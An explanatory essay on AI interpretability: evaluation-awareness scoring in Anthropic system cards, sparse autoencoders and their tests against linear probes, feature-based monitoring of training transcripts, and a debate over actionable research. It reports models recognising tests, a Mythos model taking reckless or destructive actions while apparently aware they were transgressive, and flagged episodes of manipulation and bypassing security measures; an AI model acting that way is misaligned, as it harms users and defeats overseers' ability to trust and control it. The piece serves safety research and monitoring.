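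Anthropic's latest system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, uses a different method to measure evaluation awareness. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scores how far the model internally treats the situation as a test, from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or has no connection to what the model does. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's recognition of a test to a particular choice.

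For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that this affects its confidence in the model's safety. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems fair, because readers know that the audit is a less reliable guide to ordinary use but can't tell how far to adjust its results. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures at least indicate an effect of about eight percentage points.

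Evidence from inside a model can also help developers work out why it does something wrong. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. According to Anthropic, interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it carried them out. If that is right, clearer rules alone may not prevent such actions, but the analyses don't show which remedy would work.

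Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic sells the models it assesses, ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, and chooses which internal findings to describe. It publishes unwelcome results, such as the rise to 43%, which makes its accounts more credible, but readers can't know how many analyses found nothing or gave different results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an outside review that compared the card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were but did not evaluate the models.

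### Sparse autoencoders in use and under test

Researchers need to divide activations into parts that people can understand before interpreting them, because a single number in the network often plays a role in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate these concepts. It converts the activations x into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then uses z to compute an approximation of x.

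A basic sparse autoencoder computes z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and rebuilds the activations x as x̂ = Dz + c. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second keeps most of the zᵢ at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that make a particular zᵢ large and give it a label, such as "deception". They call each zᵢ a feature, though it is not an input like income.

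Anthropic's April 2026 system card has a section on large-scale monitoring of transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the card, explains that software checked the model's behavior by periodically sampling transcripts and looking for features linked to deception, distress, recognition of tests and exploitation of flaws in the reward.

The summary *White-Box Interpretability* reports that software flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached its 99th percentile, including episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security measures. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The label describes the kind of text that activates the feature and does not establish that the model felt guilt.

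The features helped Anthropic choose which transcripts to examine when there were far more than people could read. They are less useful for measuring how often something goes wrong. If the 99th percentile is calculated from the same transcripts, the software will flag about the same share whether the model behaves well or badly.

In a 2025 progress report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described disappointing results from testing sparse autoencoders on a task with known answers, detecting whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes w·x + b directly from the activations. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

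The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A classifier based on one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse on the new examples. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to do well on the new examples, because a classifier built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

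The autoencoder's features did help the researchers find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. Without this step, the linear probe might have learned the formatting and done worse, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for accidental patterns and poor data. The two studies share some researchers, including Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so they are not fully independent.

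Low error in rebuilding a network's activations is a poor sign that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features. Three of four leading types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Real networks may differ from this artificial test, but nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check against.

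Because of these results, Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority but did not abandon them. In a later post, the team acknowledged spending much of 2024 improving measures such as reconstruction error without learning much about what the autoencoders could do. It now recommends choosing a practical test early and first trying methods that take little effort, such as prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. Autoencoders did not beat ordinary steering at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested.

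*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) makes an argument that could reconcile the good and bad results: autoencoders may be weak for acting on known concepts but are powerful for finding concepts nobody has thought of. Harmful intent is a known concept, so researchers can collect examples of it to train a probe, but they did not expect the bracket at the end of a prompt. On this view, a bank that wants to detect complaints in chatbot conversations should train a simple classifier, while one that wants to find problems it hasn't anticipated might try an autoencoder, if it has access to a model's activations.

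### Research incentives and the case for curiosity

Google DeepMind's team took a long time to test sparse autoencoders against simple alternatives, and Orgad and colleagues think researchers across the field have too little reason to make such comparisons. They call research actionable if it leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if that decision serves a goal outside interpretability. The decision should be specific, and someone should have tested whether it helps. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 would score well on both criteria.

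They argue that conferences accept papers for new methods without asking for a demonstrated use, and that reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". Other areas of machine learning have benchmarks that a new method must beat, but researchers have not agreed on what counts as success in interpretability. In their view, researchers therefore compare their methods with other interpretability methods, even though a company could often get a better result by changing the prompt or training the model further. They add that some companies reward staff for complex solutions over useful ones.

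The evidence for this is suggestive. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% were criticised by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. That is striking for a workshop on this subject, but it also shows that some reviewers do ask for practical use. Orgad and colleagues don't compare the acceptance rates of practical and purely methodological papers, which would test their claim more directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues' count of conference papers fits the claim, since most of those papers mainly offered a new method.

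Orgad and colleagues want researchers to state at the start who their work is for and what decision it should inform, and to compare the result with prompting or further training. By this standard, Anthropic would need to compare its monitoring of training transcripts with a plain search for words such as "dishonest", which also activated the guilt feature. If the search found the same episodes, the autoencoder would have added little.

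The main reply is that nobody can tell in advance which research will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven work for this reason, and they agree that not every study needs an immediate application. Their own examples support him, including a 2021 study that described part of a language model as a kind of memory that pairs keys with values. The study recommended no action, but later researchers used the idea to correct individual facts in a model without retraining it. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the same point, saying that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

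Google DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should do curiosity-driven work, though its members disagree about how many. The team thinks the field already does more of this work than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. It suggests exploring freely for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the new insight makes a difference. A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that research then survives according to its results on such tasks, whether or not it produced any understanding.

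A test can also be a non-commercial task. In one experiment the team describes, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. This tests understanding directly, so basic research could compete with simpler methods on it. The researchers know the right answer because they planted the goal, though a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.
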